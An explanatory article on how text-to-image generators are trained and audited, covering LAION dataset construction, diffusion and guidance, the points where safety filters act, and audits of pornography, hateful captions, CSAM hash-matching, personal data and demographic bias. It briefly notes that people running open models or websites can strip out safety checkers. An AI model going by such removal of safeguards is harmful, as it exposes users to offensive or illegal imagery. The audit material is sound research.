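# Inappropriate content and bias in text-to-image generators: training data, user prompts and safety filters

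## How image generators are trained and where safeguards can act

A text-to-image generator is a computer model that produces an image from a written description, called a prompt. Well-known examples include Stable Diffusion, Midjourney and the image tools in ChatGPT. People use them for illustration, advertising, design and amusement. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) reports that the company's tools alone produce 4 billion images a week.

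Image generators learn from image-text pairs, which are images from the web and the text attached to them. The web contains pornography, hateful text, some illegal material and lopsided portrayals of people, and generators can produce offensive or skewed pictures even when the user didn't ask for them. Researchers have tried to work out how much of this comes from the training data and how much safeguards prevent. Much of their work concerns Stable Diffusion 1.x, a family of generators from 2022, because its makers published the model and named its training data.

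### From web page to training set

In *LAION-5B*, Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) show an image-caption pair from the dataset they built. The pair, captioned "Green Apple Chair", is the top search result for an armchair that looks like an apple. Several billion other pairs entered the dataset the same way.

The image-text pair starts on a web page. Common Crawl, an organisation that has crawled the web since 2008, saves the page in one of its roughly monthly public snapshots, each covering about 3 billion pages. The LAION group's software then searches Common Crawl's files for images with alt-text, the description a web page stores for an image. Alt-text lets screen readers describe images to blind visitors and search engines index them. Few people write it with image models in mind, and some of it is just product tags and search keywords.

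A language detector sorts the text into English, another language, or no clear language. The software downloads the image. It drops the image-text pair if the text has fewer than five characters or the image file is smaller than 5 kilobytes. It also drops files that look malicious, oversized or redundant.

The last filter does most of the cutting, and it depends on CLIP, a model that OpenAI researchers introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) and trained on 400 million image-text pairs. CLIP turns an image into one list of numbers (a vector) and a text into another, and its training brings the two vectors close together when image and text belong together. CLIP filtering, as *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) sets it out, means computing both vectors for every pair, measuring their cosine similarity, and keeping the pairs that score above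 a threshold. For an image vector $u$ and a text vector $v$,

$$\text{similarity}(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert},$$

which is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For LAION-5B the threshold was 0.28 for English pairs and 0.26 for the rest. That step cut about 50 billion candidates to 5.85 billion pairs, of which 2.32 billion are in English and form the subset LAION-2B-en. The smaller predecessor that Schuhmann, Vencu and colleagues (2021), in *LAION-400M*, had released used a stricter 0.3, a value they chose by looking at examples, and came to 413 million pairs.

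CLIP filtering checks whether a caption fits its picture, not whether the picture is safe, so a pornographic photograph with an accurate caption can pass. LAION handled safety separately. It used CLIP vectors to look for illegal material and remove it. For pornographic and otherwise offensive images, it ran classifiers and attached their scores as tags, leaving each user of the dataset to decide what to exclude. In the LAION-5B paper, Schuhmann and colleagues recommended academic use only and advised against building deployed systems on the data without careful study of the resulting models. LAION likewise describes the 400-million set as "non-curated" and not meant for real-world products. In both cases LAION distributes a list of links with captions and scores, so anyone who wants to train on the images has to download them from those links.

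According to CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card*, the developers first trained the model for 237,000 steps on LAION-2B-en at low resolution, then for 194,000 steps on a high-resolution subset of 170 million images. They trained later versions further on subsets with high predicted "aesthetics" scores. For version 1.2, they also selected images by original size and the likelihood of a watermark, and listed no safety criterion. In the same card, they warn that the training data contains adult material, that the model needs additional safety mechanisms before it is used in a product, and that it often defaults to white and Western cultures.

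### From noise to picture

Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise. In a training step on the apple chair, an encoder first compresses the image from 512 × 512 pixels with three colour values each to a 64 × 64 grid with four values per cell, about a forty-eighth as many numbers. The training program mixes this compressed image $x$ with random noise $\epsilon$ to get a corrupted version $z=\alpha x+\sigma\epsilon$, where $\alpha$ and $\sigma$ set how much image and how much noise remain. The network takes $z$ and the caption as input and predicts the noise. The program then adjusts the network's weights to reduce the squared difference between this prediction and the real $\epsilon$.

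CLIP's text encoder converts the caption into vectors, which the network takes as input. CLIP therefore affects the result both through the selection of pairs for the dataset and through how the generator represents the words of a prompt.

To make a new picture, the program runs the procedure from the other end:

1. It fills the compressed grid with pure random noise.
2. The network predicts the noise in the grid, given the prompt.
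3. The program subtracts a small part of that prediction.
4. It repeats the second and third steps, typically around 50 times, and a decoder turns the grid into pixels.

The same prompt gives a different picture from each random start. Researchers can learn very little about a generator from one image, so they usually make dozens or hundreds per prompt and report a percentage.

In the second step most generators of this type add a correction, *classifier-free guidance*, from Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. The network makes two predictions, one with the prompt and one without, and the program exaggerates the difference:

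$$\tilde{\epsilon}=\epsilon_\theta(z_t)+s\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t)\big]$$

Here $z_t$ is the noisy grid at step $t$, and $c$ is the prompt in vector form. The symbol $\epsilon_\theta$ stands for the network's noise prediction, with $\theta$ for its weights, so $\epsilon_\theta(z_t)$ is the prediction without a prompt and $\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c)$ the prediction with it. The bracket is the difference the prompt makes. The number $s$ is the guidance scale, and $\tilde{\epsilon}$ is the prediction that the program actually uses. Suppose that for one cell the network predicts 0.2 without the prompt and 0.3 with it. At $s=0$ the result is 0.2 and the prompt has no effect. At $s=1$ it is 0.3, the plain prompted prediction. At $s=7.5$, the value in CompVis' usage example, it is 0.95, far beyond anything the network predicted. (Ho and Salimans write the same thing as $(1+w)$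 times the prompted prediction minus $w$ times the unprompted one, so that $s=1+w$.)

One network can make both predictions because the developers hide the caption in a random share of training examples, which was 10% in the last stage of training Stable Diffusion 1.4.

*Generative Models* (2026), a textbook, explains that a guidance scale above 1 makes pictures match the prompt more closely but vary less. In a toy example with three classes of points, Ho and Salimans show that stronger guidance crowds each class into a smaller region, away from the other classes. A high scale could plausibly worsen bias, because it favors typical examples over variety. If most of a generator's "engineers" are men, the minority could become even rarer.

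### Four places to intervene

A developer who wants to prevent offensive or skewed pictures can act at four points.

- The training data. Developers can remove pairs before training or change the mix. For Stable Diffusion 2.0 they filtered out sexual images rigorously, but, as Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Latent Diffusion*, point out, the filter did not extend to the text encoder, which came already trained.
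- The model. Developers can alter the weights after training so that the model no longer produces some concept, which is called concept erasure, or they can leave the weights alone and steer each denoising step. Safe latent diffusion does the steering with the guidance formula above, by adding a third prediction for a list of unwanted concepts and pushing away from it.
- The prompt. A word list or a classifier can refuse a request before any image exists, or software can rewrite it, for instance by adding "female" to "doctor". A filter at this point has only the text to go on, and a harmless-sounding prompt can still lead to an offensive picture.
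- The finished image. Stable Diffusion comes with a "safety checker", an image classifier that withholds pictures it flags.

The four safeguards differ in how easily a user can remove them. People who run an open model on their own computers can leave out the prompt filter, the steering and the image checker, but they must train the model further to undo a change to the data or the weights. Websites can also leave out the checker. Schramowski and colleagues tested the image generator on lexica.art, a site for Stable Diffusion pictures, with examples they knew the checker would withhold, and the site produced the images.

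In practice, safeguards against bias can act at fewer points than those against inappropriate content. *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues, 2026) maps proposed remedies for bias onto the steps of image generation. The remedies it covers change the prompt, the weights, the text vectors or the denoising, but none filters the finished image. This makes sense because an image filter checks one picture at a time, while a skew towards male engineers, for example, shows up only across many pictures.

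### What counts as inappropriate

The working definition of inappropriate content in this field comes from *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018), in which Gebru and colleagues proposed a standard questionnaire for publishers to document their datasets. One item concerns material that, viewed directly, might offend, insult, threaten or cause anxiety. Schramowski and colleagues applied that wording to images and narrowed it to seven categories: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking images and illegal activity.

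The definition depends on a viewer's reaction, so the same image can be inappropriate for one person and not for another. Schramowski and colleagues call the notion highly subjective and give the example of nudity in an oil painting, which an adult artist may find perfectly acceptable but which is a problem if the user is a child. Judgments also differ between cultures, and a painting that hangs in a public museum in one country may be considered unfit for public display in another.

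Researchers still have to label each image as inappropriate or not, and the rule they use affects the rate they report. For sexual content, Schramowski and colleagues counted only images with exposed genitals, not other provocative pictures. A stricter rule would have given a higher rate for the same generator. A percentage of "inappropriate" images is therefore hard to interpret without the rule used to label them.

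### Three meanings of bias

"Bias" can refer to several different measurements, which the example of engineers helps distinguish. *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (Seshadri, Singh and Elazar, 2023) compared Stable Diffusion's pictures of engineers with the training images whose captions mention an engineer. About 10% of the generated engineers looked female, compared with 25% of those in the training images.

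Representation bias means that a group appears more or less often than some stated reference. Women make up 10% of the people in the generated pictures, which is 40 percentage points below an even split but 5 points below a workforce in which, say, 15% of engineers are women. A claim of representation bias is therefore unclear unless it names the reference.

Stereotyping bias occurs when a generator associates a group with roles, traits or settings that the prompt did not ask for. Suppose that, in a hundred pictures of engineers, eight of the ten women sit at a desk while eighty of the ninety men stand on a building site. Raising the number of women to fifty would balance the count but could leave that pattern unchanged. In practice, unbalanced counts and stereotypes overlap, since showing engineers mostly as men is both, and Smith and colleagues list several of the same studies under both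 headings.

Bias amplification means that the skew is larger in the generated images than in the matching training images. Seshadri and colleagues measure it as

$$A=|G-50|-|T-50|,$$

where $G$ is the percentage of women in the generated images and $T$ the percentage in the training images. For engineers this gives $40-25=15$ points of amplification. But everything hangs on the word "matching". The prompts contained no gender words, whereas many training captions do ("female engineer"). Among training images whose captions lack such words, only 10% of the engineers looked female, and with $T=10$ the amplification is $40-40=0$. So the generator made the imbalance much worse or merely reproduced it, depending on which training images one takes for comparison.

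### What current generators use

Newer designs keep much of this structure. Smith and colleagues describe current systems as a text encoder, a central network and a compression stage. The central network is now often a transformer, the architecture behind language models, rather than the older U-Net. Many systems also use flow matching instead of noise prediction, so the network learns which direction leads from noise to an image. Some recent generators handle text and images in one model, which may produce an image piece by piece, as a language model produces words.

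Open training data has changed more in how it is processed than in where it comes from. *MONET* (Aubin, Quintana and colleagues, 2026) started from 2.9 billion raw image-text pairs and kept 103.8 million, about 62% of them from LAION-2B-en and COYO, another public collection scraped from the web. By far the largest cut came from requiring a minimum resolution and aesthetics score, which reduced those two sources from over 2.8 billion images to roughly 91 million. The safety filters, which discarded an image if any one of several classifiers flagged it, then removed about 2.5 million from a merged pool of 121 million. AI models wrote new captions for the remaining images. About 13% of the final images were made by other generators, whose skew could pass to models trained on them.

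It is mostly unknown whether the big commercial generators use anything similar. In *Into the LAION's Den*, Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023) criticized the papers introducing Google's Imagen and Parti for withholding critical details of the training data, and there is little sign of improvement since. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a yearly scoring of AI developers' openness, reports that the average score fell from 58 out of 100 to 40, and that training data is among the subjects companies disclose least about. The 2025 edition added new indicators and new companies, so part of the fall may come from a harder test. Midjourney tied for the lowest score, 14. Its score is the index's clearest evidence on image generators, because most companies entered a language model; Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers*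 (2025) lists OpenAI under its reasoning model o3, for example.

Outsiders can compare generated images with the training data for Stable Diffusion 1.x and a few other open models. For the commercial products that now make billions of images a week, they can only enter prompts and examine the results.

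## Audits of sexual, hateful and illegal material in training data

An audit of a training set examines the data directly, without running any generator. LAION published its lists of links, so outsiders could audit them, but a person viewing one image per second, day and night, would need about 185 years to get through LAION-5B. Auditors therefore select some of the image-text pairs and leave most of the judging to software, and their figures depend heavily on the selection and the software.

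### Ordinary searches in LAION-400M

LAION-400M came with a search page that showed the images whose CLIP vectors most closely matched the words a visitor typed. Users soon complained that harmless searches brought up pornography. For *Multimodal datasets*, Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe (2021) searched for words such as "big", "small", "Asian", "Nigerian", "Aunty" and "Abuela" (Spanish for grandmother). Every search returned images that clearly came from pornographic websites. The results included rape scenes and doctored pictures of female celebrities.

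These searches prove that the material was in the dataset, but not how common it was. The search page showed only the closest matches among 413 million images, so a few hundred pornographic ones could fill the results. CLIP might also link a word like "Latina" to pornography regardless of the dataset's make-up. To get a count, Birhane and colleagues downloaded the full list of captions and links. They selected the captions containing "Desi" (a term for people of South Asian descent), "Nun" or "Latina", then checked each caption and its web address for seven words, including "porn", "sex", "adult" and "hot".

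| Word in the caption | Captions | Pairs with a listed word | Of these, tagged "NSFW" (not safe for work) by LAION |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desi | 34,516 | 11,782 (34%) | 164 |
| Nun | 16,766 | 2,761 (16%) | 273 |
| Latina | 37,769 | 10,658 (28%) | 918 |

LAION had estimated that under 1% of the images in the whole dataset were NSFW. Both figures could be right, because the three words cover only about 89,000 captions, or 0.02% of the dataset. The count suggests that pornography clustered around certain words for women, which an average over the whole dataset would not show.

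LAION's tags look poor in this comparison, with 79% of the suspect pairs for "Desi" marked as unlikely to be NSFW. But the word list was also crude. "Hot" also describes food and weather, and if the check accepted parts of words, it would have matched the "hot" in every "photo" in a web address. It's therefore unclear from the count alone how many pairs were missed pornography and how many were false alarms. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that the job needs much more sophisticated tools than word matching.

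In its next dataset, LAION-5B, LAION again labelled suspect images and left most of them in. It replaced the three-way tag ("unlikely", "unsure", "NSFW") with a score from 0 to 1, which a new classifier computed from each image's CLIP vector. LAION recommended a cut-off of 0.5 for users who wanted to exclude the most explicit images. Birhane and colleagues write in *Into the LAION's Den* that LAION reported 96.1% accuracy for this classifier on 3,000 hand-labelled images. At the same error rate, it would mislabel about 90 million of the 2.32 billion images in LAION-2B-en.

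### Hateful captions in a small and a large dataset

The 2021 audit also found harmless pictures with offensive captions. An image classifier can't catch those, and a generator learns from captions as well as pictures. In *Into the LAION's Den*, Birhane and colleagues therefore examined only the text, to see whether it had become worse as LAION's datasets grew.

They ran captions through pysentimiento, an open-source text classifier trained to detect misogyny and racism. It gives each caption three probabilities: that the text is hateful, that it targets particular people, and that it is aggressive. From these they computed the Hate Content Rate,

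$$\text{HCR}(\tau)=\frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\big(\max\{h_i,\,t_i,\,a_i\}>\tau\big),$$

where $N$ is the number of captions, $h_i$, $t_i$ and $a_i$ are the three probabilities for caption $i$, and $\tau$ is a threshold, usually 0.5. The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ stands for 1 if the condition in brackets holds and for 0 if it doesn't. The rate is thus the percentage of captions with at least one score above the threshold. The researchers also computed it for each score separately.

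LAION had split LAION-400M into 32 files and LAION-2B-en into 128. The researchers drew 100,000 captions at random from each file, which gave samples of 3.2 million and 12.8 million. At a threshold of 0.5 the rate was 0.298% in the smaller dataset and 0.344% in the larger. (The paper attaches the same two figures to hateful text alone, so it isn't quite clear which version of the rate they belong to.)

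The paper's abstract gives the increase as nearly 12%. This is a deliberately conservative figure, comparing the top of the confidence interval for LAION-400M (0.304%) with the bottom of the interval for LAION-2B-en (0.341%). The central estimates differ by about 15%. The absolute change is small, from 298 to 344 flagged captions per 100,000. Even at lower thresholds, the rate for hateful text reached only about 0.7%. Still, 0.344% of LAION-2B-en is about 8 million captions.

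Birhane and colleagues conclude that scale exacerbates hateful content. Sampling error can't explain the higher rate in the larger dataset, because the samples are very large and the two intervals don't overlap. But size alone can't explain it either, since a random tenth of any dataset has, on average, the same rate as the whole. The rate must have risen because the pairs in the larger dataset came from different sources or passed a different filter. LAION did change the filter, lowering its CLIP threshold for English pairs from 0.3 to 0.28, which Birhane and colleagues mention as a possible explanation.

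A change of 0.02 in the cut-off affects many pairs because so many score close to it. Knowing Machines, a research project that examined how LAION built its data, found that raising the cut-off by just 0.01 would have removed 937 million pairs, or 16% of LAION-5B. The looser filter may have let in a lot of poor text, such as captions stuffed with search keywords. Birhane and colleagues also suspect that LAION drew more heavily on low-quality parts of Common Crawl as it expanded. Growth could therefore still be indirectly to blame, because a team that wants five times as many pairs may have to accept worse ones. LAION's files list the similarity score of every pair, so it would be fairly easy to test whether the looser filter was responsible by dropping all pairs below 0.3 from LAION-2B-en and measuring the rate again.

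The classifier is the other weak point. *On Hate Scaling Laws for Data-Swamps* (Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, includes a few captions with their scores. A plea to a man to burn his pants gets 0.517 for aggression, and a T-shirt slogan telling the reader to shut up gets 0.559 for targeting, so both would count towards the Hate Content Rate. A partisan headline about government spending and immigrants gets 0.902 for hate, about as high as some descriptions of violent pornography.

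When true cases are this rare, even a very good classifier can produce mostly false alarms. If it wrongly flagged just 0.2% of harmless captions, about two thirds of the flagged captions in LAION-400M would be mistakes. Such errors wouldn't produce a difference between the datasets if they were equally common in both, but they could if the larger dataset contained more of the headlines and slogans that the classifier misreads. Birhane and colleagues say that they know of no research on how pysentimiento performs on different topics or varieties of English, and they ask others to repeat the test with different classifiers. The evidence supports a small rise in flagged text between these two datasets, but not a general law about dataset size.

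Their finding about filters is more robust because it doesn't depend on comparing datasets. Among LAION-2B-en pairs whose images scored 0.5 or more on LAION's NSFW classifier, pysentimiento rated 6.25% of captions as probably hateful, compared with 0.24% among the remaining pairs. An image filter therefore removes the pairs most likely to have hateful captions, but there are few of them. Given the overall rate of 0.344%, roughly two thirds of the hateful captions must belong to images that pass. Some of those captions describe sexual violence against women, even though the pictures are inoffensive. Birhane and colleagues recommend filtering text and images together.

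### Looking for images that researchers may not view

Auditing for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) requires a different method because holding or viewing it is illegal in most countries. In the United States, even searching for it can be a crime, so researchers can't browse a dataset and count. Before 2023, the evidence of CSAM in LAION-5B was anecdotal. According to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* (2023), someone reported a suspicious entry in August 2022 to Hugging Face, a site that hosted the dataset. Seven months later, a LAION engineer replied that the link was dead and that he had removed the entry.

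In *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, Thiel (2023) of the Stanford Internet Observatory made the first systematic attempt to measure child sexual abuse material (CSAM) in training data. He relied mainly on hash matching. A hash is a short string of characters computed from an image. Child protection organisations keep lists of hashes of images that their analysts have confirmed as CSAM. Anyone with access to a list can compute the hash of another image and compare it with those on the list, which identifies known images without anybody having to open them.

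A cryptographic hash changes completely if a single pixel changes, so it finds only exact copies of a listed image. A perceptual hash, such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA, stays nearly the same when someone resizes or recompresses the image, so it also finds altered copies. Neither can detect an image that nobody has listed yet.

Thiel described the procedure in an interview with Hendrix (2023), in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*:

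1. He took links that LAION's classifier had scored as most likely unsafe and submitted the web addresses to PhotoDNA. Microsoft's service fetched and checked the images, so Stanford never downloaded them.
2. He passed the matches to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, whose analysts may lawfully view such images. They confirmed matches and weeded out errors.
3. He searched the dataset for images whose CLIP vectors lay near those of confirmed CSAM, and submitted these to PhotoDNA too.
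4. A classifier from the child safety organisation Thorn scored images that PhotoDNA had not matched, to find abuse images missing from the lists. The Canadian analysts checked the highest-scoring ones.
5. He compared exact hashes in the dataset's metadata with a list from the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children.

MediaPost's *AI Data Trained On Models Containing Child Sexual Abuse* reports that PhotoDNA matched 27 images in the first segment Thiel tested. A search for images similar to those 27 produced 2,773 candidates, of which 1,954 were still online, and PhotoDNA matched 88 more. Only 43 of the 88 were distinct images, and some appeared up to eight times. Repetition in training data makes a generator more likely to reproduce an image.

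The investigation covered over 32 million entries, according to The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023). It found 3,226 suspected instances of CSAM, of which outside experts validated 1,008. Press reports that day confused these counts or gave others. David's *Researchers uncover child abuse imagery in popular AI training dataset* (2023), for example, gives "at least 1,679". The most reliable figure is 1,008, because people who could legally view the images had checked them.

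Scaling that number up from 32 million entries to 5.85 billion would probably overstate the total, because Thiel started where he expected to find most and the rest of the dataset probably contains far less per million entries. But the report calls its result a significant undercount, because the hash lists are incomplete, LAION's unsafe scores are imperfect, and about 30% of the links he checked were already dead, although the images may have been online when developers trained their models. Thiel told Hendrix that his "gut feeling" was that the real total was two to five times what he had found.

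LAION had tried to keep such images out with a filter that used CLIP to compare each image with a set of unwanted terms. One of the terms was "underaged", a legal concept that a model like CLIP has hardly learned to recognize in images. Thiel considers this approach a missed opportunity and argues that LAION could have removed all the known CSAM by checking its images against the hash lists while building the dataset.

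The audit does not establish how much these images affected any generator. Thiel says that developers trained the first versions of Stable Diffusion on a broad part of the dataset, including images with high unsafe scores, where he found most of the CSAM. Stability AI, the company behind later versions, told 404 Media that its own models used a filtered subset and that another company, RunwayML, had released version 1.5. A model trained on adult pornography and ordinary photographs of children can also combine the two. Thiel writes that the presence of CSAM doesn't necessarily change the output drastically beyond this ability, but that it probably has some influence. Only a comparison with a model trained without the images could show how much they changed the output.

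### The takedown and Re-LAION-5B

LAION withdrew LAION-5B and LAION-400M on 19 December 2023, a day before the Stanford report came out. It later complained that it had learned of the findings from a Bloomberg journalist, not from the researchers, who had known of the problem for weeks or months.

If LAION had deleted a few thousand entries and published the new version, anyone with the old one could have compared the two to get a list of links to CSAM. Thiel at first thought he could help remove the links, but came to believe that the datasets needed a much more drastic overhaul.

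For its cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, LAION (2024) hid the illegal links it removed among millions of others. It had already computed exact hashes of the images in early 2023 for an unrelated security purpose. It compared these with about 16 million hashes from the Canadian centre and Britain's Internet Watch Foundation, plus a list from Thiel, so it never had to open a link. It removed 2,236 links, including the 1,008 from the Stanford report. The matches for the three lists total 2,861, so the lists presumably overlapped. LAION also removed links to private photographs of children that Human Rights Watch had reported.

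LAION then released two versions. For the "research" version, it removed another 65 million pairs that had an unsafe score above 0.95 and suspicious words in the caption. For "research-safe", it lowered the threshold to 0.45 and removed 176 million pairs, about 3% of the original, to exclude most pornography. Anyone comparing the old and new lists would find tens of millions of missing links, nearly all of them legal.

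LAION calls its figure of 2,236 links a "strict upper bound" and argues that it refutes claims of many thousands of links. LAION is right that many of the 2,236 links are probably dead. But the bound applies only to images on the partners' lists, and mostly to exact copies of them. The count could miss a resized copy of a known image, or any abuse image that no analyst has seen. It therefore doesn't contradict Thiel's guess, which also covered material he had no means of identifying.

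The new release doesn't change old copies of the dataset or models already trained on them, but it has helped with newer datasets. For MONET, Aubin and colleagues used only the LAION-2B-en images that are also in the "research-safe" version. This step removed 1.29 million images, about half of all those removed by their safety filters. As a final check, they inspected the 100 nearest neighbours of a small set of known NSFW images and found nothing harmful. This result is encouraging, but the check was very limited for a pool of 118.6 million images.

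### Abuse images in a safety dataset

NudeNet, a dataset used to build safeguards, contains similar material. It has more than 700,000 images from social media, image hosts and pornography sites, and a widely used nudity classifier of the same name was trained on it. In 2025 the Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset* reported nearly 680 images in NudeNet that the centre knows or suspects to be abuse material or other harmful images of minors. Over 120 of them show victims the centre had already identified. The analysts searched only for images they already knew of, so the total is again a minimum.

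The collection had been available for download since June 2019. The centre found more than 250 academic works that cite or use the dataset or a classifier trained on it. It reviewed 50 of them, and 29 relied on the classifier. Much of the research on safer image generators also uses NudeNet to detect nudity in images, so its results depend partly on a tool trained on some of the material that researchers want to keep out.

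### Personal data in CommonPool

DataComp CommonPool, which another group released in 2023, is larger than LAION-5B and lists 12.8 billion image-text pairs. The group also started from Common Crawl, and it filtered out images and captions that its software flagged as NSFW. In *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) looked for information about identifiable people, which such filters don't address.

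The researchers downloaded a random 0.1% of the dataset, 12.8 million pairs, in April 2025. Software extracted any text visible in the images, and a detector searched this text and the captions for names, addresses and identity numbers. The detector often mistook random digits for bank accounts or ID numbers, so the researchers checked the flagged items by hand and counted only the ones they could confirm. They found credit cards, passports, driving licences, social security numbers and birth certificates, including documents of children.

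Because the sample was random, each item in it represents about a thousand in the full dataset, unlike the items found by Thiel's search. Hong and colleagues therefore estimate that CommonPool contains at least 136,000 images of real people's résumés. Such estimates are rough for rare items, and 21.4% of the links no longer worked. The researchers present their results as a lower bound.

Hong and colleagues also tested CommonPool's face blurring. The dataset's download program blurs faces by default, using positions that an algorithm marked in advance. The researchers had found 142 image-text pairs that link a person's full name to their religion, ethnicity or sexual orientation. Of these images, 139 showed faces, but the algorithm had marked faces in only 119. They estimate that it missed at least 100 million images of real human faces across the whole dataset. Users can also switch the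 blurring off.

Many of these details were already public, for instance in a news article about a student who had attended a queer event. Hong and colleagues argue that agreeing to appear in an article doesn't mean agreeing to be included in training data. People can ask for removal, but they first have to find out that they are in the dataset. When one person found their medical records in LAION-5B, a member of LAION replied that the website hosting the images was responsible.

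It isn't known whether any popular image generator was trained on CommonPool. But CommonPool's makers say it overlaps substantially with LAION-5B, so Stable Diffusion's training data probably includes some of the same documents.

### Datasets that outsiders cannot inspect

Most commercial generators are trained on undisclosed data, and sources can disagree about which datasets a model used. Hong and colleagues list Google's Imagen among the models trained on parts of LAION-5B. Google told 404 Media that Imagen never used LAION-5B, and that only an unreleased first research model had used LAION-400M.

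LAION and CommonPool both drew on Common Crawl, and both still contained harmful material after their makers filtered them. Audits of these public datasets support the inference that any company building a private dataset from the open web at this scale will also collect pornography, hateful captions, personal documents and CSAM in its raw data. Google's researchers found pornography, racist slurs and harmful stereotypes when they examined LAION-400M.

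Public datasets are a poor guide to how much of this material remains after a company filters its own training data. A company can filter far more strictly than LAION did. Google's image filters for *Conceptual Captions*, an earlier and much smaller dataset, included a pornography detector and removed more than 65% of the candidates. A company can also filter less than LAION did, or filter badly, and nobody outside would notice. Thiel told Hendrix that he suspects the problem exists in closed models "to varying degrees", and he wants their training data opened to audits like his.

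Hash matching would be a partial step in that direction, since a company could check its own images against the lists and publish the number of matches without releasing any data. Birhane and colleagues encourage such self-audits but consider them less credible than independent ones.

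## Audits of who appears in training data and how they are described

A generator trained on millions of photographs of men in suits and far fewer of women in suits can learn a skewed view of working life, even though the pictures are harmless. A filter for pornography or abuse is not designed to remove such pictures. To find these skews, auditors have to count the people in the training data, and web datasets come without any record of who is in them.

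In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025), Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues labelled every person their software could find in the dataset. Earlier studies, such as the count of engineers by Seshadri and colleagues, had covered selected occupations or looked only at captions. With the new labels, researchers could also test how well skew in the data predicts skew in the models trained on it.

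### Labelling 200 million people

Girrbach and colleagues worked with a copy of LAION-400M from September 2022, which still had about 91% of the original pairs.

1. An object detector drew a box around everything it identified as a person, about 277 million boxes in all.
2. The researchers discarded boxes with a side shorter than 30 pixels, because software and human annotators no longer agreed reliably on gender below that size. This left 199.9 million boxes in 107.5 million images.
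3. Three AI models that can answer questions about images labelled 3 million of the boxes as female, male, mixed (several people of different genders) or unclear. The researchers selected 100,000 boxes, nearly all of them ones on which the three models agreed.
4. They trained a much smaller classifier on most of this selection and ran it on all 199.9 million boxes.
5. For race and ethnicity they used seven categories (Black, East Asian, Latino, Middle Eastern, South Asian, Southeast Asian and White) plus "unclear". They found candidates by searching captions for country names and ethnic terms. A box entered the training set for a category only if all three models chose that category and it matched the search term. A second classifier then labelled the whole dataset.

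By this count, about 42% of the boxes show men and 35% show women. Only 17% of the images show both, so most captions accompany people of only one gender. White people are the largest racial group, at about 28% of boxes, four times the share of Black people, the next largest group. More than half of the boxes are labeled "unclear" for race, so White people make up at least 56% of those with a racial label.

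Girrbach and colleagues ran the same tools on CC12M, a separate collection of 12 million image-text pairs from the web. The mix of people was similar, but somewhat more were White. LAION's particular choices therefore probably don't explain the result, although both counts share any errors the classifiers make.

### Crime words, tone and topics

The researchers next searched the captions for 63 words connected with crime, such as "burglar", "fraud", "terrorist" and "arrest". For each group they computed the relative change

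$$\Delta=\frac{p_{\text{crime}}-p_{\text{all}}}{p_{\text{all}}},$$

where $p_{\text{all}}$ is the group's share of the whole dataset and $p_{\text{crime}}$ its share of the images with a crime word in the caption. They left out images with unclear or mixed labels. The baseline has to leave them out too, or the shares before and after would not add up to the same total. With White people at roughly 56% of those with a label, their relative change of −22% means a fall to about 44%. Black people (+51%) go from roughly 14% to 21%.

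In images with crime words, the share of Middle Eastern people was about three times what would be expected (+206%). Southeast Asian (+20%), Latino (+19%) and South Asian (+13%) people also appeared more often than expected, and East Asian people less often (−22%). The share of men was 57% higher than expected, which would put them at around 80 to 85% of the images with crime words and a clear gender. The increases for men and Middle Eastern people are not directly comparable, because men start at just over half of the images and their share cannot double, while the share of Middle Eastern people starts at 3% and can triple and still be small.

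A person pictured with a crime word in the caption could be a prosecutor, a victim or an actor rather than a criminal. The list also contains "battery", which must often mean the electrical kind in a dataset full of product captions. Such false matches are unlikely to explain a tripling for one group. News photographs of war and terrorism are a more likely explanation. Whatever the cause, a generator trained on these images is exposed to the same pairing of faces and words.

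The captions' tone follows a similar pattern. Girrbach and colleagues scored it with VADER, a program that rates text by its positive and negative words, and excluded neutral captions. Of the rest, 33% of those describing men were negative, compared with 21% for women and a high of 40% for Middle Eastern people. But captions with a positive tone can still be disrespectful. The classifier that Birhane and colleagues had used to detect hateful captions gave higher scores to captions of women than to those of men.

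For a broader view, an AI model wrote a description of each person, and the researchers looked for topics that occurred unusually often with a group. They used pointwise mutual information,

$$\text{PMI}(i,t)=\log\frac{P(i,t)}{P(i)\,P(t)},$$

which is zero if group $i$ and topic $t$ occur together only as often as chance would have it, and positive if they do so more often. Middle Eastern men scored high for Islam, weapons and the military, Black men for basketball, football and assault, and Southeast Asian women for markets and fruit. The topics for White people included ageing, pregnancy and flowers. Girrbach and colleagues conclude that the dataset treats White people as the default, the people who illustrate subjects that concern everyone.

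This is the least solid of their results. They used country names to find training examples for the race classifier, so some regional topics were bound to turn up. Other topics are mistakes: "Java (programming language)" scored high for Southeast Asians because of the Indonesian island, and "curling" for Black women probably refers to hair. The model that wrote the descriptions may also be biased. It used crime words twice as often for Middle Eastern as for White people, though in well under 1% of descriptions, and the researchers acknowledge they can't easily separate the model's bias from that of the pictures.

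### How far to trust the labels

The gender classifier matched 97% of the labels in its test set. That test was fairly easy, because the set consisted almost entirely of boxes to which the AI models had given the same label, and all three models had done so for only 73% of the original 3 million boxes. On two other datasets, labeled by people, the classifier scored 95% and 90%. Error rates of 5 to 10% are about as large as the seven-point gap between men and women, but they could produce that gap only if the classifier mistook women for men much more often than the reverse. In the test set, it made the two mistakes at nearly equal rates.

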